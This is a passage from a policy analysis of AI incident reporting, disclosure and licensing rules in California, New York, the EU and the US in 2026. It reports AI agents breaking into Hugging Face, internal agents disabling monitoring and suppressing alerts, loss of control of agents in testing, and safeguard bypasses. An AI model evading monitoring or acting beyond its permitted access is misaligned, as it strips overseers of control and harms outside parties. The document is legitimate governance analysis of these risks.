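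These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found a problem while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's final Act has no whistleblower protection, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes. Like California, New York allows members of the public to report incidents, but the Act gives no special protection to an employee who does so.

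### Which incidents count

The 15-day and 72-hour deadlines apply only to "critical safety incidents", which the two states define in the same way. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
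- A model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but no deaths or injuries were reported and nobody has suggested the damage came near $1 billion. Unless the agents also deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, the attack was probably not a critical safety incident. The law may therefore not require companies to report an autonomous cyberattack like this one, even though it was written partly because of the danger of such attacks.

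A different OpenAI case comes closer to the definition. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers could still argue about whether the agents used deception and how much they increased the risk of a catastrophe.

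The EU's duty seems to have reached further in practice. Virkkunen confirmed to ECO that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported such incidents to the AI Office.

The reporting periods also begin at different points in the two states. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose staff see suspicious logs on the 1st of a month and confirm an incident on the 20th. New York could expect a report by the 4th if the logs already justified a reasonable belief. A developer in California could argue that it discovered the incident only on the 20th and had until early the next month to report it.

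Both states require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police, which may not be the office that handles the other reports.

### Whether officials can understand the report

Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the New York department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. That experience should help more with rules on protecting model weights than with judging whether a biology test was hard enough.

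The two offices must review developers' incident reports. For summaries of risk from internal use, the laws only require the offices to provide a confidential way to submit them and to restrict who can read them. No provision requires anyone to analyse the summaries or compare them with test data.

The incident reports may also lack detail. A report has to contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. That is enough to alert an official, who would then need to ask for logs and test results to find the cause.

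California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule for the summaries on internal use as long as it informs the office, while New York requires the office to agree. The difference matters because models can improve a lot between reports, and a developer has most reason to ask for a longer interval when it is making rapid changes.

Kolt and colleagues argue that a government body receiving such information needs secure ways to handle it, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They also say that no single body has to receive everything, and that a cybersecurity or biosecurity agency might be best placed to receive information in its field. New York's law allows the office to pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, so it could consult specialists elsewhere.

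Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. If that information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for such tests, though it would not comment on which models it would test.

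The EU AI Office needs enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate for its work and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The report forecasts need rather than measuring current performance, but its judgment is consistent with the office's slow progress through the answers it received in 2026.

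### Whether anyone can act

A developer in California would comply with SB 53 if it truthfully reported that its new model can guide a beginner through growing a virus, and released the model in accordance with its own framework. The Act doesn't let officials order the developer to add a safeguard. They could pass on what they learn from incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, or look for another law to use.

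Customers, journalists and competitors may put pressure on a developer over the documents it publishes. They can't do this with incident reports or summaries of internal use, because California and New York exempt these from public records requests. From January 2027, California's office will publish annual incident totals that don't identify the companies involved, and New York's will start a year later.

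Fines for breaking the disclosure rules are also low. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while even the smallest company in the large-developer class earns almost $1.4 million a day. Suppose such a company would lose $5 million by publishing an unfavourable result, and had a 10% chance of being caught if it illegally hid the result. The expected fine would be $100,000. The company might still publish, because being caught would hurt its reputation more than its finances, but the fine alone would hardly persuade it. A prosecutor might also be able to count one concealment as several violations, which would raise the maximum fine.

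New York's office can make rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting duties, such as a duty to report what a developer learned after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such broad power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's office could perhaps use its power to ask for reports of near misses, although a developer might challenge a rule that went far beyond the incidents the Act defines.

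The EU has much stronger powers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, a fine of 3% would be €1.5 billion. The fines also apply to companies that ignore the Commission's information requests or answer them incompletely.

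### The first EU information requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported the first information requests on August 26, although Mondaq dates them to August 29. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance.

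The second group shows roughly how well the duty to publish had worked. More than a year after it took effect, dozens of companies had not published a document that anyone could check for on their websites. This suggests that a publication duty without enforcement leaves large gaps, even when compliance is easy to observe. Some of these companies may not have been breaking the law, since a company that receives an information request is only being asked to explain itself.

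The safety requests led the AI Office to send OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on November 6, including which models had behaved unexpectedly. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow.

By early December the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps starting that month or in January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' answers. The AI Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during the companies' internal research. If the exemptions did cover such research, the Commission would have the least power to demand information about the work outsiders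 know least about.

The attack on Hugging Face took place in mid-July, so the Commission was still assembling the facts more than four months later. That may be quick enough to decide on a fine, but it would be too slow for an official with two weeks to decide whether to act on a release.

The AI Act also lets companies that build products on someone else's model complain to the Commission's AI Office that the model's developer has broken the rules. These companies may notice faults that the developer hasn't reported, and they have less reason than the developer or its competitors to keep quiet about them. But they depend on the developer for their products and have no access to models it uses only internally.

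### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. On November 16 he sued the company. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to a CyberScoop report quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those cases.

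OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the organisations affected. He also said the state was singling OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which is specific to AI. Attorney General Bonta likely used them because SB 53 may not have required a report on the attack, and because he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, whereas SB 53 provides only for limited fines. The most prominent action by a state with a frontier AI law therefore seems to have relied little on that law's reporting rules.

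The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. It cites the company's report in October that its agents could disable monitoring, and a later research paper in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. This shows that public information can help an official to act. But other developers may conclude that prosecutors could use their disclosures against them, and publish less. A legal duty to report reduces this problem, because every developer must disclose the same things and faces a penalty for failing to do so. It does so only for the facts that the duty covers, which is another reason why the narrow definition of an incident matters.

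### Objections to disclosure

Guha and colleagues doubt that developers can predict a model's effects. This is only a partial objection to these laws, which mostly require developers to disclose things they know, such as which assessments they carried out, the results, and which incidents followed. But a summary of an uninformative test does not inform regulators, and an official could mistake a long document for good evidence.

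They also doubt that agencies can verify what they receive, a concern that applies especially to New York and California, whose laws mainly require documents. A developer could run ten versions of a test and summarise only the most reassuring one, and an official reading the summary could not tell that the other nine existed. The ban on misleading statements helps only if someone discovers the omission. Whistleblowers and outside evaluators make discovery more likely, but both states let the developer decide how much to involve outside evaluators, though it must report its decision.

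The burden on companies is a weaker objection to the current American laws. Smaller companies, those below the $500 million revenue threshold, are exempt from the most demanding duties, and developers can include the required transparency report in the model or system card that many already publish. California's legislature found that the major developers had adopted published safety frameworks as good practice before the law required them. For these companies, much of the extra cost comes from legal review and keeping reports consistent.

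Keeping the burden low in this way could leave some serious risks uncovered. California acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year from January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt any changes.

The most difficult objection is that disclosure can cause harm. A detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen could guide someone who wants to make one. A description of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a model, avoid it. Competitors could copy a disclosed training method and speed up the race that regulators worry about. Redaction prevents these harms but sometimes removes evidence that officials need.

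### Different information for different readers

Kolt and colleagues divide information into three groups and suggest giving it only to those who need it. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the proposal partly reflects what people at a large developer thought acceptable.

| Information | Government | Other participating developers | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer trains and uses its models, including upcoming training runs | Yes | No | No |
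| Risk assessments, dangerous abilities, incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards, security standards and internal procedures | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This answers part of the secrecy objection, since a government can learn about an upcoming training run without the developer's competitors finding out. It also helps with verification, because independent experts see the safety information and advise officials on what to ask for. An office with one or two engineers could then get a biologist's opinion of a biology test.

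Including near misses goes well beyond the American laws. Kolt and colleagues observe that existing databases of AI incidents mostly record tangible harm from released systems. A near miss can teach nearly as much as an accident, with far less harm. If an engineer happens to catch an agent copying its own weights, other developers would want to know how it got that far.

Developers would receive information only if they also contributed it. This would give them a reason to take part even without a legal duty, and would stop developers from benefiting without contributing. It would probably work best among companies with similar amounts of information to share. Suppose five developers each know of ten safety problems, none of which the others have found. Each shares ten and learns of forty. If one developer is far ahead and knows of forty problems while the others know of two each, it shares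 forty and learns of eight. The developer whose information matters most would have the least to gain, so governments would still need to impose a legal duty on that company.

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the three groups also overlap. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a way to make the product more useful. They give no exact rule for deciding whether competitors should see such a method. Developers could call almost anything commercially sensitive if the decision were theirs, and a regulator would need to understand the method before deciding.

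SB 53 already has a simpler version of this arrangement, in which developers publish redacted documents and send confidential reports to the state. It has no separate channel for independent experts to see the confidential material, and other developers learn little beyond anonymised totals. Such a channel would bring in more expertise, but it would also increase the number of people who could leak the material.

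### What to disclose about internal models

Confidential channels are of limited use if the law doesn't specify what developers should report through them. SB 53 calls for summaries of risk assessments on internal use, and the EU's Code of Practice, which guides developers on complying with the AI Act, calls for a description of how a model has been used, including in developing other models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither specifies what information developers should include. Two companies could therefore both comply but give answers that can't be compared.

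They propose a standard set of questions in four groups:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal models relate to public ones, how they score on tests of AI research skills, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to them.
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, whether they work without human direction for minutes or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
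- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the models and whether it has checked that they can't fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

These would have given officials a better chance of noticing Anthropic's acceleration. A developer would find it hard to explain away, in general terms, a rise in internal test scores together with a shift of computing power towards internal models. Answers to the questions about human review would also show how likely someone is to catch a model that inserts faulty code.

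Charnock and colleagues define an internal model as any model that a developer uses for sensitive work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining its core systems, even if customers can use the same model. This closes a loophole in definitions that cover only unreleased models. Under those definitions, a developer could release a model and stop reporting on its internal use, even though the model still had access to the company's training code.

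They suggest reporting test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A developer that made major updates on days 20 and 50 of a quarter would report on both days, whereas under SB 53's usual schedule an official might hear nothing until the quarter ended. But the developer would have to decide what counts as major, and internal models often change continuously.

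Most of the objections apply more strongly here. Details of computing use could reveal a new training run long before the model's release, and news that one company had moved much of its computing to AI research might push others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would give the public only broad summaries and share the details with regulators or with outside parties bound by confidentiality agreements. Some facts, such as which family a model belongs to, could become public after a short delay. The researchers accept that summaries can't remove a company's fear that a regulator will dislike what it reads.

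They answer that developers benefit from finding worrying practices early. This is true if the developer expects to bear the losses from a later accident, but less convincing if the harm would fall on outsiders. California's use of OpenAI's reports also gives companies a new reason to be cautious.

The proposal also relies on tests that may soon stop being useful. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the research-skill tests they recommend are hard to run reliably and that the best models may already score close to the maximum, a problem Anthropic had already run into with its own tests. Questions about human review and how long models work alone would stay informative for longer, because the answers describe what the company does and don't depend on how hard a test is.

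Their best evidence that openness improves safety comes from hands-on testing. One METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI after the companies gave them non-public versions of their filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen the safeguards. A company's written answer about how it had stress-tested its monitoring would not have included flaws the company had missed.

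## Licensing of frontier AI

A developer that meets its disclosure duties may release a model even if it has missed a serious flaw or reported an alarming one. Licensing instead forbids release until the developer persuades an official to allow it.

### How a licence works

Suppose a law required a licence to release any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Releasing one without a licence would be illegal even if the model were safe. To apply, the developer would submit the required evidence, such as test results on whether the model helps with biological weapons, a description of its safeguards and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer would probably also have to let the licensing agency's testers use the model.

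Officials would check the evidence, repeat the most important tests and send the developer questions. They could then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a range from unrestricted release to no release, with release under safeguards in between. A condition might reserve the model's advanced biology features for laboratories that the developer has screened.

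The developer's duties continue after it receives the licence. Anderljung and colleagues note that companies in licensed industries generally have to keep reporting to the government and follow safety rules. An AI developer might have to repeat its risk assessment whenever somebody finds a way to make the model more capable. If it broke a condition, or its evidence turned out to be wrong, the agency could suspend or withdraw the licence. Withdrawal works for a model that runs on the developer's own servers but does little once people have downloaded the weights, so for open models the agency has to rely almost entirely on its decision before release.

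Licensing laws differ in how far they specify requirements in advance. Guha and colleagues contrast gun licences in some US states, which require specified courses and background checks, with export licences, which officials decide case by case. Applicants know what they must do when the requirements are fixed, but officials who decide case by case can respond to dangers the law doesn't list.

### How the burden of proof changes the evidence

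The burden of proof can decide whether a developer may release a model. In this example with invented numbers, an official who has seen no evidence thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Under a power to block, the official must show that the model is more likely to be dangerous than not. Under licensing, the developer must show that the chance is below 1%. Without further evidence the estimate stays at 10%, so the developer may release the model under the first rule but not under the second.

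Suppose a test passes every safe model and 5% of dangerous ones. Of 1,000 models like this one, 900 safe models and 5 dangerous ones would pass. A model that passed would have a 5 in 905 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.6%, which is low enough for a licence. The developer has a strong reason to run the test, because it can't sell the model without a licence. If it didn't need one, it could skip the test and release the model anyway.

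Licensing therefore removes much of the reward developers get from avoiding knowledge of dangers, at least those the agency asks about. It also lets officials treat missing evidence as unfavourable without proving their suspicion, which gives legal force to the extreme scepticism in Milgrom's unravelling argument.

Licensing may also get officials answers sooner. The European Commission was still assembling the facts about the Hugging Face attack four months after it happened. A licence applicant has a reason to answer quickly, because it loses sales each day an official's question goes unanswered.

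Licensing is less effective at revealing unfavourable facts that the developer already knows. Suppose a dangerous model had an independent 5% chance of passing the test on each run. A developer that ran the test 20 times would have a 64% chance of at least one pass. An official who saw only that pass would estimate a 0.6% chance that the model was dangerous, when the correct figure was nearly 7%. One remedy, which Guha and colleagues suggest in discussing registration, is to have developers register their pre-release tests along with the data and metrics they use. The agency could then ask for the results of the other 19 runs.

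Developers of safe products also bear the burden of proof. In the example, 900 safe models have to wait for a test so that the agency can stop 95 dangerous ones. If no test existed, the agency would have to refuse all 1,000.

### Licensing a company, a training run or a release

A licence can apply to a company or to a particular activity, such as training a model or releasing it.

| What needs a licence | When officials decide | What they can examine | What they may miss |
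|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Before it starts frontier work, and again at renewal | Security, staff and safety procedures | Dangers specific to one model |
| A training run | Before training starts | Plans, risk assessments and protection against theft | Abilities that appear only during training |
| A release | After training | Test results and safeguards for the finished model | Harm during training or internal use |

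Licensing a model's release resembles approving a medicine, and officials have the most evidence at the release stage. But Anderljung and colleagues argue that a release licence may be inadequate on its own, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally during development. A company might also never release a model, and instead use it to produce inventions to sell.

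The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches support this argument, because a release licence would have come too late to prevent either. A training licence could have required OpenAI to isolate the agents better, though an official approving the plan might have missed the same weakness the company did.

A company licence is better suited to internal systems that change continuously, since officials would judge how the company manages changes instead of approving each version. But withdrawing the licence would stop all of the company's frontier work, so officials may hesitate to do so over a single bad model, and the company will know this.

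### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

Sam Altman proposed licensing to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 as one part of a wider regulatory framework. Microsoft's blueprint from the same year would have licensed both large models and the data centres that host them, according to Guha and colleagues. Licensing data centres would give officials a second way to find an unlicensed model, since the model has to run somewhere.

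Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent oversight body that would license companies to deploy sophisticated general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses. Applicants would have to provide information about their models, test them before deployment, report incidents, run programmes to manage risk and data, and accept audits. The proposal made disclosure a condition of the licence. Guha and colleagues describe this arrangement as common outside AI.

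A bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would instead have required licenses for "dominant" platforms, defined by number of users and sales. Guha and colleagues object that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a company can launch a transformative model without being dominant first.

Anderljung and colleagues included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not every author endorsed every claim. They were more cautious about licensing than many summaries of their paper imply. They thought it could be too burdensome for the models of 2023, and that it would be justified only where there was evidence of potential large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. In the meantime, they wanted governments to invest in safety standards and in better information about what developers were doing.

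Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes "approval regulation" for the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before a large training run and again before release, with monitoring afterwards. Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025) cites it on how aircraft certification could be adapted to frontier AI. Congress had enacted none of these proposals when the federal government began to control releases in 2026.

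### The American release controls of 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, after officials argued for weeks about how restrictive and how mandatory a testing programme should be. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of hacking ability. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorised a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

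Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from others at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to a later Anthropic statement summarised by MLex (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards.

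The letter relied on a law about emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why both uses were new. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

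Two White House offices next asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (June 25, 2026). OpenAI launched the model for about 20 organisations on June 26, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The same day, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies.

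By July 1 the Commerce Department had withdrawn the controls on both Anthropic models. Government testers at CAISI examined GPT-5.6 further while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described the talks as a "collaborative back and forth" and said OpenAI had made many changes during them.

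The White House announced in early August that the voluntary framework was complete, but showed it only to participating companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that month, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

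By December the administration was also pursuing voluntary audits, an approach that does not make any release depend on official permission. Six companies that had signed its "AI accord", including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

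### Whether this was licensing

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. It says the government had decided what standards models must meet, who could use them early and when companies could release them. It also regards the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, which made later cooperation voluntary in name only.

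The administration disputes this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had received a green light. A White House official responded that "no such permission is required or granted", that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and that any testing is voluntary.

The measures of 2026 fit the definition of licensing to different degrees.

| Measure | Legal prohibition | What it amounted to |
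|---|---|---|
| Letter to Anthropic, June 12 | Yes, on access by foreign persons | A licence in form, and in effect the recall of two models already on sale |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None | A request that OpenAI had reason to think it could not refuse |
| August framework | None | Voluntary review under unpublished rules |

GPT-5.6 is the most disputed case. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so the cooperation didn't begin with the threat. But Axios also reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Fable 5 was still unavailable, and OpenAI could easily see that refusing might keep its own model off the market too. OpenAI seems to have needed permission in practice, although no law required it.

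The Center for American Progress calls the action against Anthropic a stark contradiction of the executive order. The action contradicted the policy the order announced, but not quite its wording, because Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises and the Commerce Department relied on export law.

### The companies' complaint

Anthropic said the government's response was far out of proportion to the problem it had found. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the bypass technique exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without any bypass.

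Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem small, and outsiders could not easily check its claim because the government did not publish its evidence. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for restricting every foreign person on those grounds, regardless of country or purpose. A concern about Chinese or Russian spies does not obviously justify cutting off an American company's staff in Canada.

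OpenAI objected more mildly, saying in its launch announcement that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems. It still accepted the limited preview, which it considered the strongest path to a broader release.

Neither company objected in principle to government power over releases. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

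### A gatekeeper without published criteria

The government gained information by controlling releases. CAISI ran additional tests on GPT-5.6, had access to OpenAI's experts and saw the company make changes before the public release. California's law would have given officials documents about the model, but no right to test it or influence when OpenAI released it.

Licensing loses part of this advantage when the criteria are unpublished. The developer in the earlier example ran the test because it knew that a pass would earn a licence. If it did not know which test mattered or what counted as a pass, it might run the wrong test or wait for officials to ask. Anthropic says it had worked with the American and British governments and others for thousands of hours on attacks against Fable 5's safeguards. It could not have known from any published rule that one narrow bypass would be enough to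 take the model off the market.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable but argues that a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training, whether a model will need review. Governments can make this predictable without revealing how they test models. American export rules long published the encryption key length that triggered controls, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The same approach would suit AI, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them.

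The executive order allows up to 30 days of access, but De Mooy points out that outsiders don't know when the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it ends. She recommends letting the developer release the model once the period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

If a developer could release a model whenever the regulator missed its deadline, the burden of proof would return to the government on the last day, and an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by running out of time. If no answer meant no release, officials could hold back a model indefinitely without giving a reason. A law could reduce both problems by allowing one short extension and requiring a written explanation.

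Days after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The government may therefore have learned more about frontier models in the summer of 2026 while the public learned less. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, said that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026).

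### Whether an agency can judge the evidence

A licensing agency has to write criteria, assess applications, watch for violations and withdraw licences. Guha and colleagues doubt that the government can hire and keep enough technical staff for this. They add that a single new agency might duplicate the knowledge of existing ones, such as the FDA, which had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. Anderljung and colleagues warn that an agency with too little expertise risks capture and weak enforcement. They suggest precautions such as independent experts, regular staff rotation and a waiting period before former regulators can work for the companies they oversaw.

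Licensing helps reduce the information asymmetry by putting the burden of proof on the developer. An official who doesn't understand an application can withhold approval until the developer explains it. OpenAI's experts in Washington played roughly this explanatory role. But an applicant's explanation is a weak check on the applicant, and officials under pressure to decide may approve applications they don't understand.

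Mistakes may also do more damage under licensing than under a disclosure duty, because an official who misreads an application gives the public a false government assurance, rather than only failing to pass on a warning.

A licensing agency's job would be more manageable if it reviewed very few models, but Guha and colleagues expect the number that need review to grow, because better methods let developers match the performance of large models with much less computing power. The agency could raise its threshold to keep the number small, but it would then stop reviewing models as capable as those it used to consider dangerous.

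### Whether the standards are ready

Crash tests work because they imitate real crashes, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. Guha and colleagues ask how regulators can set a standard for a technology not designed for a particular task. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that no robust, comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities existed, and that their own definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

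An agency could avoid part of this difficulty by basing licences on a few specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or autonomous hacking, and leaving other uses to other laws. The executive order takes this approach, focusing on hacking. But the tests for these dangers are also imperfect, and models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested.

If developers cannot prove that a model is safe enough, a licence with a strict burden of proof becomes a ban. Anthropic, which raised this problem in June, suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. It argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would essentially halt all new releases. A workable licence must therefore define how much risk the public should bear, which better tests can't determine because they only measure the risk.

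Licensing is also difficult because a developer may change a model after the agency has approved it. The FDA has begun to accept plans that describe limited future changes to a medical device, so that one approval covers them all. Guha and colleagues warn that this flexibility may not suit every field. A frontier developer often can't predict what new abilities further training will bring.

The speed of a licensing review matters for the same reason. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 less than three months after the government restricted Mythos 5. A ten-month review, the median for standard drug applications in 2018, would have ended long after customers wanted the next model.

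A threshold based on computing power is easy to check beforehand but can miss dangerous models. De Mooy notes that developers can keep a training run just below the threshold, or add abilities afterwards with training that uses little computing power. She would use the threshold only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do. Neither method works on a foreign developer that ignores American law. Guha and colleagues warn that American demand for AI models may encourage overseas companies to evade a burdensome licence.

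Licensing is still possible despite these problems, but they are a reason for officials to keep the scheme narrow and try it out first. Guha and colleagues suggest "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. Regulators and companies could then learn which evidence is useful before regulators start blocking models that lack it.

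### Whether incumbents gain

The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition agency, has made this objection, using the phrase "moat digging". Established companies can afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires, but newcomers may not. A $20 million review would cost 4% of yearly revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.04% for one earning $50 billion. Guha and colleagues add that licensing is especially prone to capture, and cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health care occupations.

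The framework was unpublished, and companies that had not been briefed might stay out of the review because they knew too little about it, according to industry concerns described in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Organisations that got early access to restricted models also had a head start in using them, and outsiders did not know how the government had chosen those organisations. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

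The secrecy is easier to correct than the cost. A government can publish its rules, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller companies. A high licensing threshold would also exempt most newcomers, since few can afford to train a frontier model. Licensing would then mainly limit competition from companies trying to catch up with the leaders, and these are the companies most likely to lower prices.

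The events of 2026 also don't show that incumbents always benefit. Anthropic, one of the largest developers, lost sales of its best models for 19 days. The framework exempted open models from review, which helps their developers but means a dangerous open model would go unreviewed.

### Whether officials would abuse their power

An official who can refuse a licence can use that power to punish an enemy or reward a friend. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that lets its own party use a new model before an election and denies it to the other party. It also notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, this dispute led some people to suspect that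 the government was singling Anthropic out.

The evidence for that suspicion is thin. The government asked OpenAI to restrict a model of similar ability within two weeks, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But when officials publish neither their criteria nor their reasons, outsiders cannot tell an honest decision from a vindictive one. The developer cannot easily challenge either in court, because it doesn't know which claim to dispute.

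De Mooy would give developers a written explanation of any restriction, a stated way to get it lifted and an appeal to another authority. The Center for American Progress would add court review and perhaps let Congress overrule the decision. These safeguards would slow the government in an emergency unless it could restrict a model first and justify the restriction soon afterwards. They would also improve the information that licensing produces, because officials who expect a judge to read their reasons have to collect evidence for them.

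### What the US Constitution allows

A president cannot create a general licensing scheme by executive order. Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to pass a new law, because the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine requires clear authority from Congress when an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. The customer suing over the June directive similarly argues that the Commerce Department exceeded its statutory powers.

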